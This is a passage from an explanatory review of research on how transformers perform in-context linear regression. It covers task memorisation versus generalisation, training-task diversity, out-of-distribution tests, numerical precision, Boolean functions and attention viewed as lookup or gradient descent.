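When trained on more tasks, the network behaved less like stored-task averaging. It did worse than it could have on the training tasks but much better than stored-task averaging on new ones. With $2^{15}$ training tasks, it was about as accurate as ridge regression on new tasks, while stored-task averaging over the same training tasks was still much less accurate.

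The researchers also tested tasks on a path between two stored weight vectors, rescaling each task to the average length of the two. The midpoint is a new task. The network trained on $2^5$ tasks matched stored-task averaging along the whole path, and was worse than ridge regression in the middle. With $2^{10}$ tasks, the network's error at the midpoint was between those of the two methods, and with $2^{15}$ it equalled ridge regression's.

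In another experiment, the researchers kept each pool fixed and increased the amount of training by raising the batch size from 256 prompts to 512 and then 1,024. The extra training pushed the network towards storing the tasks when the pool was small, but above a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), it made the network more like ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold.

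This threshold is much higher than the 64 tasks at which the errors begin to separate. A network trained on 1,000 or 10,000 tasks, which is between the two, handles new tasks better than stored-task averaging does, but further training moves it back towards the stored tasks.

### Why missing the training optimum matters

The network trained on $2^{15}$ tasks was somewhat less accurate on those tasks than the optimal method, which averages over the stored tasks, even though it had been trained on each one thousands of times. On tasks it had not been trained on, it matched the best method.

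In Garg and colleagues' main experiment, training draws a new weight vector for every prompt. The training optimum is then regression itself, so a match with regression shows only that training succeeded. If training instead draws from a finite pool of weight vectors, the training optimum differs from ridge regression, so reaching that optimum can't explain why a model agrees with ridge regression on new tasks.

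The transformer might still be averaging over training tasks that it has stored imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues built a predictor of this kind by replacing each stored vector with a Gaussian centred on it. They chose the width of the Gaussians to give the lowest error on new tasks, which is more help than a real network gets. This predictor did better than one that averaged over the exact vectors, but the transformer did better still.

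The transformer also probably has enough room to store the training tasks. The $2^{14}$ tasks amount to about 131,000 numbers, and by the usual count a transformer of this size has around 1.6 million weights. This comparison is rough, since the network also needs weights for retrieving and comparing tasks.

Training may also have stopped too early. To check, the researchers trained a smaller, 4-layer network, whose threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, for 2 million steps instead of 500,000. The threshold did not move. For most task pools below it, the network came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away. The time of closest approach grew roughly as $T^{0.47}$, where $T$ is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks nearly doubled it. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks that pattern broke, and the network was still getting closer to ridge regression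 when training ended. The researchers acknowledge that any real training run is finite and that theirs reduced the learning rate over time.

The threshold's growth with dimension also counts against storage. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, doubling with the dimension. If the network needed a stored task close to every new one, the threshold would grow exponentially with dimension. With $2^{20}$ tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while stored-task averaging fell further behind as the dimension rose.

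A network trained on a large enough pool of tasks seems to store the shape of the distribution the tasks came from, not the individual tasks. When the researchers drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the networks approached the best predictor for Laplace tasks, which isn't ridge regression.

### What happens with longer training

Networks trained on medium-sized pools of tasks can learn to generalise and then lose the ability. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained 2-layer networks on pools of 1 to $2^{15}$ tasks, and on unlimited tasks. For intermediate pools, the error on new tasks fell early in training and then rose, as the network's predictions moved first towards ridge regression and then towards averaging over the stored tasks.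 The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Ridge regression is simpler, so the network learns it first. Averaging over stored tasks is more complex but gives a lower training error, which matters more as training goes on.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's outputs. They used linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network estimates how often each type of ball comes out of an urn. For each one they defined a memorising predictor, which in regression is stored-task averaging, and a generalising predictor, which in regression is ridge regression. They then measured where the network lay between them:

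$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}\right)$$

Here $h$, $G$ and $M$ are the predictions of the network, the generalising predictor and the memorising predictor, and $d$ is the distance between two sets of predictions. The relative distance is 0 if the network matches $G$ and 1 if it matches $M$. In the example above, after one label of 5, $G$ estimates the slope as 4 and $M$ as 3. A network that estimated 3.8 would have a relative distance of 0.2. A network that estimated 10 would have a relative distance of 0, the same as a perfect match with ridge regression, so the relative distance has to be read alongside the absolute distances, which the researchers also report.

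Their maps of this measure have two main regions. Networks with few tasks behave like the memorising predictor, and networks with many behave like the generalising one. In between, longer training takes a network from generalising to memorising. To explain the boundary, the researchers model the network's output as a mixture, $\pi M + (1-\pi) G$, where the weight $\pi$ depends on the number of training steps $N$:

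$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. $\Delta K$ is how much more complex that predictor is, which the researchers estimate by compressing each predictor's code along with the data it needs. The memorising predictor's data include the list of tasks, so $\Delta K$ grows with the pool. The researchers fit the formula to the networks' predictions to get the constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and a power $\beta$ that they apply to the complexities before subtracting them.

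Early in training $N$ is small, the complexity term dominates, and the mixture is mostly $G$. As $N$ grows, the accuracy term overtakes it and the mixture shifts to $M$. A larger pool delays the switch in two ways: the list of tasks gets longer, and the memorising predictor's advantage shrinks because an average over many tasks is already close to ridge regression. The switch happens at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\, \Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

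In the urn task, $N^*$ grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues found slower growth in regression, $T^{0.47}$, but they timed when the network came closest to ridge regression. $N^*$ is the point at which the network has gone halfway to the stored tasks, so the two results don't conflict.

In linear regression, the formula accounts for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average, with only three fitted constants for each set of 11 training runs. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to prompts from the training tasks and leave its extension to new tasks for later work. In three of the classification conditions, the complexity estimate worked only after they multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. A good fit to outputs also doesn't establish that the network contains two procedures and mixes their answers.

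They also dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. In regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, they found the predictions moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor over 100,000 steps, but faster towards the memorising one, so the relative distance kept rising. A network can approach both because the two predictors are close together when the pool of tasks is large.

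This shows that distance to ridge regression alone can hide a drift towards storage. It doesn't settle what happens above the threshold, since pools of 256 and 512 tasks are far smaller than the $2^{14}$ at which the other group's main network changed direction, and the networks and noise levels differ. Wurgaft and colleagues think every network they examined would probably turn away from ridge regression eventually, but this is an extrapolation, and their formula allows an exception because $N^*$ goes to infinity as $\Delta L$ goes to zero.

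There is some evidence for such an exception in a related setting. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained 2-layer networks on sequences from Markov chains, which are rules that give the probability of each next symbol from the current one. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them. With more chains, the networks learned to predict sequences from unseen chains, but they later lost this ability if they were trained on fewer than roughly 7,000. Above that number, the ability seems to last indefinitely. Gibson, Cui and Reddy extrapolated the 7,000 threshold from how quickly the period of generalisation lengthened as the number of chains rose, and the fraction of chains that the networks memorised gave a consistent estimate.

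The lower threshold depended on the training process as well as the data. It about doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the generalising strategy, and rose about tenfold when they helped memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain. They attribute this threshold to a race between the two strategies, which use different circuits, and the upper threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can store.

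*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar division in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Training error falls regardless of the number of tasks, but test error rises during training with few tasks and falls steadily with many.

### Diversity beyond the number of tasks

A pool can contain many tasks that are all alike, so Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how different the training tasks were. Each training task was a weight vector of length 1 in 10 dimensions, drawn from a cap around one point on the sphere of such vectors. A 15° cap contains only vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and a 180° cap is the whole sphere. Each prompt had 50 examples, and in the main experiment every training prompt used a newly drawn task.

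Networks trained on tasks from caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. With wider caps, the error was low everywhere, even for tasks opposite the cap's centre on the sphere. When the labels had noise with a variance of 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

The best predictor for tasks from a cap gives no weight to tasks outside it. With many examples, its estimate settles on the task in the cap nearest to the true one, just as it settled on 3 when the true slope was 5. For a 120° cap and a true task at 175°, the nearest task in the cap is 55° away, which gives a squared error of 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The transformers did far better than this predictor. Goddard and colleagues conclude, as they did for finite pools, that the network handles outside tasks because it hasn't fitted the training optimum.

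In 10 dimensions, however, the wider caps leave out few tasks. Most of the sphere's surface is near its equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of all tasks and a 135° cap about 99%. Any cap wider than 90° also contains the exact opposite of every task it leaves out. A network that has learned to flip its answer when all the labels flip could use this to handle the missing tasks, though the experiments don't test for it. The share of the sphere covered can't be the whole explanation, because the change also came near 120° in 3 dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75% of the surface.

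To see how this kind of diversity combines with the number of tasks, the researchers trained 480 networks on pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different widths. The networks fell into three groups. Those trained on too few tasks for the width of their cap fitted the training tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks only inside that cap, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap handled tasks anywhere on the sphere.

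The networks trained on narrow caps don't fit neatly into either lookup or regression. Given only a few examples, they beat least squares on new tasks inside the cap because they had learned what such tasks have in common. They were neither retrieving a single stored task nor running a general regression.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity in terms of low-dimensional subspaces and finds that, with enough of it, a model can handle tasks that have zero probability under the training distribution.

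Turnbull and Simon attribute the effect of pool size to the statistics of the tasks. They break stored-task averaging into a series of increasingly complex terms. The simplest uses only the average task in the pool. The next important term is a scaled-down version of the uncorrected shortcut from the previous section, the sum of each input in the prompt multiplied by its label, and it works for any task. Later terms depend on finer features of the pool, such as how lopsided or heavy-tailed it is, and they pull the estimate towards particular stored tasks.

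A kernel method learns these terms in order as the number of training prompts grows, so it generalises before it memorises. On this account, a generalising solution is a partly trained memorising solution. The account is only approximate for transformers. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, the shortcut term recovers 64% of the true weight vector on average, and the transformers in the pool experiments came much closer to ridge regression than this term does.

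Turnbull and Simon tested the theory's prediction about transformers. They trained 12-layer networks on pools of 256 tasks, all adjusted to have an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. The pools differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian. With ordinary random pools, the networks approached ridge regression and then began to memorise. Reducing the kurtosis to 0.3 times its usual value delayed memorisation, and with no kurtosis the networks kept generalising throughout training. All three pools had the same number of tasks, far below the $2^{14}$ threshold.

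A more extreme test used only four tasks in 3 dimensions, placed symmetrically around zero, and a simpler network in which training changes only the output weights. Given 96 examples per prompt, the network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks, and it hadn't started to memorise after a billion training prompts. A small pool of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee lookup. Pools are usually drawn at random, though, and then more tasks do help, because a larger draw is closer to Gaussian.

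*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a model with fixed features to one that learns its features, on pools of 24 to 192 tasks. Adding tasks narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new tasks for both models, but the fixed-feature model lost accuracy on old tasks, while the feature-learning model mainly improved on new ones.

### Reading an error curve without the training history

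Transformers of the same general design can thus average over stored tasks, do something close to ridge regression, or start with regression and move to stored tasks later. The outcome depends on the tasks in the pool, the size of the network and the length of training. An error curve for new tasks shows the result at only one point in training.

For example, Garg and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 fixed weight vectors, and it had low error on new tasks. This rules out stored-task averaging at the point where training stopped, provided that averaging over those 10,000 vectors would have done clearly worse, which they didn't measure. But Garg and colleagues worked in 20 dimensions, and 10,000 is below the thresholds of $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks that Raventós and colleagues found in 16 and 32 dimensions. If those thresholds carry over to noise-free prompts, more training on the same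 10,000 vectors would have moved the network towards its stored tasks, and the error curve doesn't show this.

Their main network is less likely to change in this way, because each of the 32 million weight vectors it was trained on appeared in a single prompt. But the training optimum and regression coincide in that case, so the network's error curve can't show whether it would have generalised from a limited set of tasks.

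## Where does the match with the best method break down?

If two methods give nearly the same answers on a set of prompts, a network that closely matches one also closely matches the other. For example, on noise-free prompts with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, least squares makes no error, and ridge regression with a small penalty of 0.3 has a normalised error of about 0.0005. Garg and colleagues' transformer has an error of 0.0006. It could be carrying out least squares or ridge regression with small mistakes, or using some other method that comes close to both on these prompts.

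The two methods give different predictions on other prompts. If every input shrinks to a tenth of its size, least squares stays exact, but the penalty in ridge regression counts for 100 times as much relative to the inputs. This raises ridge regression's squared error to about 29% of the average squared label. Researchers need prompts like these to identify which method a network uses.

### How far apart the candidates must be

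Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, work out how much disagreement is enough. They study agents, which are models that choose actions such as tool calls and then see the results, so their argument applies to regression only by analogy. They compare a trained network with a list of candidate policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action after a given history. The distance between two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$ over a fixed set of histories $h_i$ is

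$$d(\pi,\mu) = \sum_i q_i\, \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_i),\, \mu(\cdot \mid h_i)\big)$$

The $q_i$ are non-negative weights that sum to one. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions.

Suppose every pair of candidates is at least $\Delta$ apart, and the network is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. If $\Delta > 2\varepsilon$, no other candidate is as close, because each is at least $\Delta - \varepsilon > \varepsilon$ from the network. If each measured distance may be off by up to $\zeta$, then $\Delta$ must exceed $2\varepsilon + 2\zeta$.

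For regression, a natural distance between two methods is the root-mean-square difference between their predictions, in units of the typical label. On prompts with 40 examples, Garg and colleagues' transformer is $\sqrt{0.0006} \approx 0.024$ from least squares, so the test can separate least squares from a rival only if the two are at least about 0.05 apart. Every smoother whose weights depend only on the inputs is at least $\sqrt{0.29} \approx 0.54$ from least squares, so ordinary prompts are enough to choose least squares over those smoothers. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.3 is only about 0.02 from least squares, so ordinary prompts can't distinguish the two.

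Candidate policies often behave alike on ordinary histories, so Wu and colleagues search for histories on which the policies disagree strongly. They fix this set before examining the trained network, which keeps its behaviour from influencing the choice of test. They also point out that their method finds the closest policy on the list and doesn't identify a unique internal algorithm. Some policy will be closest even if the list leaves out the right one.

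### Training on half of the directions

Garg and colleagues gave unusual prompts to a network trained on inputs in every direction. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, restricted the training instead. They trained the same kind of 12-layer transformer on noise-free prompts of up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. In one version, all training inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace and the weight vectors could point anywhere. In the other, the weight vectors lay in the subspace and the inputs could point anywhere.

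The researchers then tested each network on prompts from the other 10 dimensions, at right angles to the training subspace. Inside the training subspace, each network was about as accurate as least squares until the prompt held enough examples to determine the answer. With more examples, least squares was more accurate by several orders of magnitude. Outside the subspace, least squares worked as well as before, but the network's error was much larger. The error rose gradually as the researchers moved the test inputs from one subspace to the other. Training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference.

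Least squares can't fail in this way because its prediction depends on the inputs only through their inner products with each other and with the query. Rotating the inputs and query together preserves these inner products, so the prediction stays the same. One such rotation maps the training subspace onto the one orthogonal to it, which turns a familiar prompt into an unfamiliar one with the same labels. A network that ran least squares would have the same average error on both kinds of prompt.

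The same holds for ridge regression, gradient descent from zero, and both k-nearest-neighbour prediction and kernel smoothing with Euclidean distance, because they all use only lengths and angles. So the result counts against nearest neighbours as a full description of the network as much as it counts against least squares.

Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of whether language models can replace specialised ones, recommends a general measure of this kind:

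$$\max_{\pi}\, \lvert f(x) - f(\pi(x)) \rvert$$

Here $\pi$ is a change to the input that should not change the answer, and $f$ is the model. In regression, $\pi$ could be any rotation of the whole prompt. The measure can be computed without knowing the correct answer, and it can reveal a difference in method even where average errors look similar. Rezaee found only two studies that report a related measure.

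### What the best predictor for the training tasks would do

Some methods treat directions differently, and one of them is the best predictor for the restricted training tasks. In one version of these tasks, the weight vectors lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, so the parts of the inputs outside it never affect a training label. The best method drops those parts and runs least squares on the remaining 10 dimensions, so it needs 10 examples where ordinary least squares needs 20.

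In the two-dimensional example, suppose the second entry of $w$ was zero in every training task, and the prompt gives $(1,0)$ with label 2 and $(0,1)$ with label $-1$. Dropping the second coordinate leaves the inputs 1 and 0, and the fitted slope is 2. For the query $(3,1)$, this method predicts 6, while ordinary least squares predicts the correct label, 5.

For a weight vector entirely outside the subspace, the labels depend only on the parts of the inputs that the method has dropped. Those parts are independent of the parts it keeps, so the labels behave like pure noise. With $k$ examples and a training subspace of dimension $q$, the expected squared error, as a share of the average squared label, is

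$$1 + \frac{q}{k-q-1}$$

(This holds when $k$ is at least $q+2$.) The table compares this method with two others, using the formulas for noise-free Gaussian prompts.

| Method | 10 examples, task inside the subspace | 40 examples, task inside | 40 examples, task outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all 20 dimensions | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Least squares on the training subspace only | 0 | 0 | 1.34 |
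| Smoothing with ordinary distance | at least 0.46 | at least 0.29 | at least 0.29 |

The method in the middle row is the best possible one for the training tasks, and outside them it does worse than always answering zero. A network that had learned it perfectly would fail Hill and colleagues' test. (Strictly, a noise-free prompt from outside the subspace contradicts every training task, so the Bayes-optimal predictor is undefined there. Assuming a tiny amount of noise gives the method in the table.)

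Two of their other results fit this account. They trained networks on weight subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, and inside each subspace the error levelled off once the prompt had as many examples as the subspace had dimensions. With 10 examples, ordinary least squares still has an error of half the average squared label, so the network trained on 10 dimensions must have been using the fact that the weights were restricted to a subspace. They also estimated the weight vector implied by a network's predictions by fitting a linear rule to its answers at many query points. The part of this vector inside the training subspace had an average length of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for the part outside. Both numbers are small next to the average length of about 3.1 for a training weight vector, so only the comparison between them is informative.

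Under the formula, the restricted method's error outside its subspace becomes very large just above 10 examples, and at 12 examples it is 11 times the average squared label. A further check is to look for this peak in the network's error on unfamiliar tasks, since a network that used the restricted method would have it too.

The version with restricted inputs is stronger evidence against the claim that the network runs least squares. The weight vectors still come from a Gaussian distribution over all 20 dimensions, so least squares is the best predictor for inputs in any direction. A network that had learned to infer $w$ in general would have predicted well on the new inputs. But training error can't distinguish least squares on the full inputs from least squares on inputs projected onto the subspace, because the two give identical predictions for every training prompt.

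Hill and colleagues also tested the projected version on queries that blended the two subspaces, and the network's errors didn't match it. The network therefore agrees with least squares on familiar prompts but follows neither version elsewhere. Smoothing doesn't explain its behaviour on familiar prompts either. With 40 examples in a 10-dimensional subspace, any smoother whose weights depend only on the inputs has an error of at least 0.15, even if it uses a learned distance.

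Changing the training distribution in other ways also changed which method the networks matched. On noise-free tests, a network trained on noisy labels had errors similar to those of ridge regression and did worse than a network trained without noise. Networks trained on one input scale got rapidly worse away from it, much as Garg and colleagues had found, but training on three scales substantially reduced this decline. Rezaee's review cites Azizian and Hasan's proof that the choice of training tasks involves a trade-off between robustness to new distributions and the number of examples needed. The networks trained on subspaces illustrate this trade-off because they need fewer examples than least squares on familiar tasks but fail on unfamiliar ones.

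### A sign of unfamiliar prompts inside the network

Hill and colleagues also compared what happens inside the network on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. They took the network's final-layer vectors, one for each input in the prompt, and found the directions along which those vectors vary most. For prompts from the training subspace, two directions accounted for most of the variation, and they were almost the same from one prompt to the next. For prompts from outside it, the variation spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

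The researchers call the stable pair of directions a spectral signature and built a detector from it. They measured how closely each prompt's two leading directions matched the usual pair, fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to the values for familiar prompts, and marked the region that should contain 95% of them. About 94% of new prompts from the training subspace fell in the region, compared with about 19% of prompts from the other subspace. For a network trained on all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91% and 93%, as expected if both kinds of prompt are familiar to it.

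A stronger signature also correlated with lower error. But that correlation was computed across familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. The signature is useful for detecting prompts unlike the training data, but it doesn't identify the method the network uses on familiar prompts, because networks with different methods could all have stable final-layer directions on their training data.

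### Is this memorisation?

Rezaee describes the subspace results as "consistent with memorization in place of algorithm execution". Whether that is right depends on what the network is supposed to have memorised. Every training prompt used a freshly drawn weight vector, and so did every test prompt inside the subspace, so recalling old prompts or tasks wouldn't have given low errors on those tests.

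The network trained on restricted weight vectors seems to have retained the subspace that contains them. Specifying a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space takes only 100 numbers, far fewer than storing the training tasks would. The network still has to work out where in the subspace the current task lies, which it can do only from the examples in the prompt.

A model can also memorise facts about its training data and run an algorithm that uses them. Ridge regression with its penalty set to match the training noise is an algorithm that depends on such a fact. Averaging over all tasks in the subspace doesn't make the method task lookup, because ridge regression averages over all tasks in the full space and would be lookup by the same definition.

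The evidence does support Rezaee's narrower claim that strong in-context regression does not by itself show that a network has learned a generalisable procedure and not a "distribution-specific shortcut". In the subspace experiments, which he treats as a counterexample, the networks' low error inside the subspace did not show how they would behave outside it. For a network trained on restricted weights, though, the shortcut is very probably a regression with the restriction built in.

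### How precise the answers are

Hill and colleagues conclude that transformers don't emulate least squares even on familiar prompts, because the gap there is orders of magnitude. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) studied this gap directly in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained transformers of up to 64 layers and gave them 20 noise-free examples in 5 dimensions, more than enough to determine the answer.

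If each layer carried out one step of an iterative method such as gradient descent, deeper networks would keep getting more accurate until they reached the limits of the computer's arithmetic. The error did fall with depth at first, faster than gradient descent reduces it per step, but then the gains shrank, and there was little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The best networks reached a squared error of about $10^{-8}$, roughly a million times worse than gradient descent run to convergence. Liu, Grogan and colleagues had earlier reported an error that levelled off at $10^{-5}$ in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, so the level where the error stops falling isn't a fixed property of transformers.

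Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication. Gradient descent for least squares requires moving information between positions, taking linear combinations, and multiplying numbers. Two-layer transformers learned each of the first two operations with errors below $10^{-8}$, but an 8-layer transformer did not get its error below $10^{-6}$ on a task that required only multiplication.

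The group also proves that one layer of softmax attention with a single head can't compute the square of its input exactly for all inputs. Softmax attention returns a weighted average of vectors that are linear in the input, so its output can't grow faster than the input. A square grows faster, so no choice of weights can make the two equal for all inputs. The theorem concerns exact computation by a single layer and allows good approximations over a limited range.

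An error of $10^{-8}$ means that a typical prediction is off by about 0.0001. With Gaussian inputs, any smoother whose weights depend only on the inputs would have an error of about 0.1 on these prompts, ten million times larger. This error floor therefore rules out gradient descent run to full precision but is consistent with approximate regression. It would also be too small to notice in most statistical uses. If the labels in 20 dimensions had noise of variance 0.25, least squares would have a normalised error of about 0.013 with 40 examples, and an additional 0.0006 from the transformer would hardly be noticeable.

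The results on unfamiliar targets are more serious. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on similar problems, then made the hidden weight vectors, and therefore the labels, 10 times larger. The network's squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$. If its predictions had simply scaled with the labels, the squared error would have risen by a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of about a million unexplained. Gradient descent kept the same order of accuracy throughout. The researchers conclude that the transformer isn't running a standard numerical algorithm, and they are right that it isn't running one exactly. But the result is also what one would expect from an approximate regression with a limited working range, since a network that approximates multiplication only over the values seen in training would fail in the same way.

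Liu and colleagues trained networks that can multiply exactly, some with linear attention and others built from gated convolutions, to carry out single steps of gradient descent. Applying these networks repeatedly brought the error down to about $10^{-13}$. Such networks reached only about $10^{-5}$ when trained in the ordinary way, on the whole problem at once. Both the design of the network and the training objective limit how close it comes to the exact method.

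### Problems other than regression

A network's success on linear regression may not carry over to other kinds of problems. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. As in the regression experiments, each prompt used a newly drawn function. The researchers measured how often the model correctly labeled the last input in each of 1,280 test prompts.

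| Task | Bits per input | Inputs per prompt, with the query | Nearest neighbour | Small neural network fitted to the prompt | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 81.3% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Half-spaces with integer weights | 20 | 70 | 70.0% | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Parity of 2 bits | 10 | 140 | 81.7% | 100.0% | 53.7% |
| Parity of 3 bits | 20 | 140 | 55.3% | 50.2% | 49.1% |
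| Labels from nearest neighbours | 10 | 100 | 100.0% | not tested | 100.0% |

A conjunction returns 1 only if certain bits have particular values, for example if the second bit is 1 and the sixth is 0. Nearest neighbours do poorly here because most of the 28 bits don't matter but still count towards the distance. The textbook method starts by assuming every possible condition, then drops any that an example labelled 1 violates. With three bits, the example 101 labelled 1 leaves the conditions that the first bit is 1, the second is 0 and the third is 1. If 111 is also labelled 1, the method drops the condition on the second bit too.

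The transformer needed about as many examples as known methods of this kind. There are about 23 trillion conjunctions on 28 bits, so it can't have stored them all. As with linear regression, neither copying from similar examples nor selecting from a list of stored functions explains the result for conjunctions. Half-spaces are the task in the table most similar to linear regression, since the label depends on which side of a flat boundary the input lies. On half-spaces, the transformer beat nearest neighbours but did worse than a small neural network fitted to each prompt.

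The transformer clearly fails on parity, where the label is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and which bits are relevant changes from prompt to prompt. With two relevant bits out of 10, it scored 53.7%, barely better than guessing, while nearest neighbours scored 81.7%. Ten bits allow only 1,024 inputs, so about 78% of the time at least one of the 139 examples differs from the query in at most one bit. Copying the label of such an example is right at least 80% of the time, because changing one bit changes the label only if that bit is one of the two relevant ones.

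Task lookup would have worked even better, because with two relevant bits out of 10 there are only 45 possible functions. Each example contradicts about half of the wrong ones, so a dozen examples are usually enough to leave a single candidate. The transformer had room to store 45 functions, but training found none of the available methods, including task lookup and a nearest-neighbour rule. Its failure on parity is therefore not evidence that transformers fall back on lookup when a problem is hard.

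### Two ways to learn the same task

Bhattamishra and colleagues then kept the same functions but changed the examples. Some prompts began with a teaching sequence, the shortest list of examples that rules out every function in the class but one. For parity of two bits, two examples are enough. If an input in which only the third bit is 1 has label 1, the third bit is relevant, and one more such example identifies the other bit. Transformers trained on prompts that began this way were perfectly accurate after the teaching sequence, including on the parity tasks they had failed to learn from random examples.

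For conjunctions, the researchers also tested networks on the kind of prompt they were not trained on. A network trained on random examples worked on prompts that began with a teaching sequence, but it made no special use of the sequence and needed more examples to become accurate. A network trained with teaching sequences did poorly without them. A network trained on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt was near-optimal on both.

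The first of these results is another case in which certain prompts distinguish between methods. After a teaching sequence, only one conjunction fits the examples, so a predictor that averaged over every conjunction consistent with the prompt would make no further mistakes. The network trained on random examples still makes mistakes at that point, so it isn't averaging in this way. Random prompts alone wouldn't have exposed the difference, because the network's accuracy on them is close to the best available.

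Bhattamishra and colleagues think the mixed network learned two algorithms and chooses between them based on the prompt, because its accuracy curves match those of the two specialised networks. But a single procedure that weighed both possibilities throughout would give similar curves. The experiment therefore shows that the network's behaviour depends on the kind of prompt, but not whether it contains two separate algorithms.

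### When the best method is lookup

The last row of the table comes from a task designed to reward lookup. Each prompt contains 100 inputs. The first 20 get random labels, and each later input gets the label of its nearest neighbour among the inputs before it. No general rule connects inputs to labels, so a model can predict the later labels only by finding the closest earlier input and copying its label. The transformer did this with 100% accuracy.

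Other network designs did worse on this task. The best of them, RetNet, reached 90.6%. The LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and has no attention, reached only 79.1%, though it also reached 100% on conjunctions. Attention seems to have mattered more for looking up a label than for learning a conjunction.

This is unsurprising given how attention is computed. Suppose the attention score for each example is $-\beta \lVert x_{\text{query}} - x_i \rVert^2$, and two examples lie at squared distances 1 and 2 from the query. With $\beta = 1$, softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer returns a weighted average of their labels. With $\beta = 10$, the closer example gets more than 99.99% of the weight, and the layer in effect copies its label. Li and colleagues proved that training can reach such a solution, at least in the setting they analyse.

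The training prompts favored lookup on this task, so a transformer that matches the best method here is looking things up. Near-optimal accuracy is evidence against lookup only on tasks where lookup does badly, such as linear regression in 20 dimensions.

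## Do the network's internals show a regression algorithm?

An attention layer can copy the label of a similar example or do part of a regression. Researchers have to look at a trained transformer's weights and intermediate values to tell which of these it does.

### Attention as lookup and as a gradient step

An attention layer contains one or more heads. At the query's position, a head scores every earlier position, turns the scores into weights, and returns a weighted sum of what those positions hold. If each position holds an input and its label, and the head passes on the labels, the output is

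$$\frac{\sum_i y_i \exp\left((W_Q x_{\text{query}})^\top (W_K x_i)\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left((W_Q x_{\text{query}})^\top (W_K x_i)\right)}$$

A single softmax head that reads out labels computes the kernel smoothing formula from the first section, with the exponential as the similarity score $K$. Training sets its query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The head's weights are positive and sum to one, so it performs prompt lookup in the narrow sense.

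A layer with two heads can avoid that restriction. Take a prompt with inputs 1 and 2, labelled 2 and 4, and the query 3. The slope is 2, so the right answer is 6. One head might give the labels weights of about 0.43 and 0.57 and return about 3.15, while the other reverses the weights and returns about 2.85. The layer can subtract the second output from the first and multiply by 20, which gives about 6. Each head averages the labels, but the layer weights them by about −3 and 3.

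Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a head returns

$$\sum_i \left(x_{\text{query}}^\top W x_i\right) y_i$$

This formula matches one step of gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly changes a fitted rule in the direction that reduces its error. For half the total squared error on the prompt, a step of size $\eta$ is

$$w' = w + \eta \sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top x_i\right) x_i$$

Starting from $w = 0$, the prediction after one gradient descent step is $\eta \sum_i (x_{\text{query}}^\top x_i)\, y_i$, which is linear attention with $W = \eta I$. Garg and colleagues' shortcut baseline is the same calculation with $\eta = 1/k$. On the two-example prompt with $\eta = 0.1$, the step gives a slope of $0.1 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 1$, so the prediction for the query $x = 3$ is 3.

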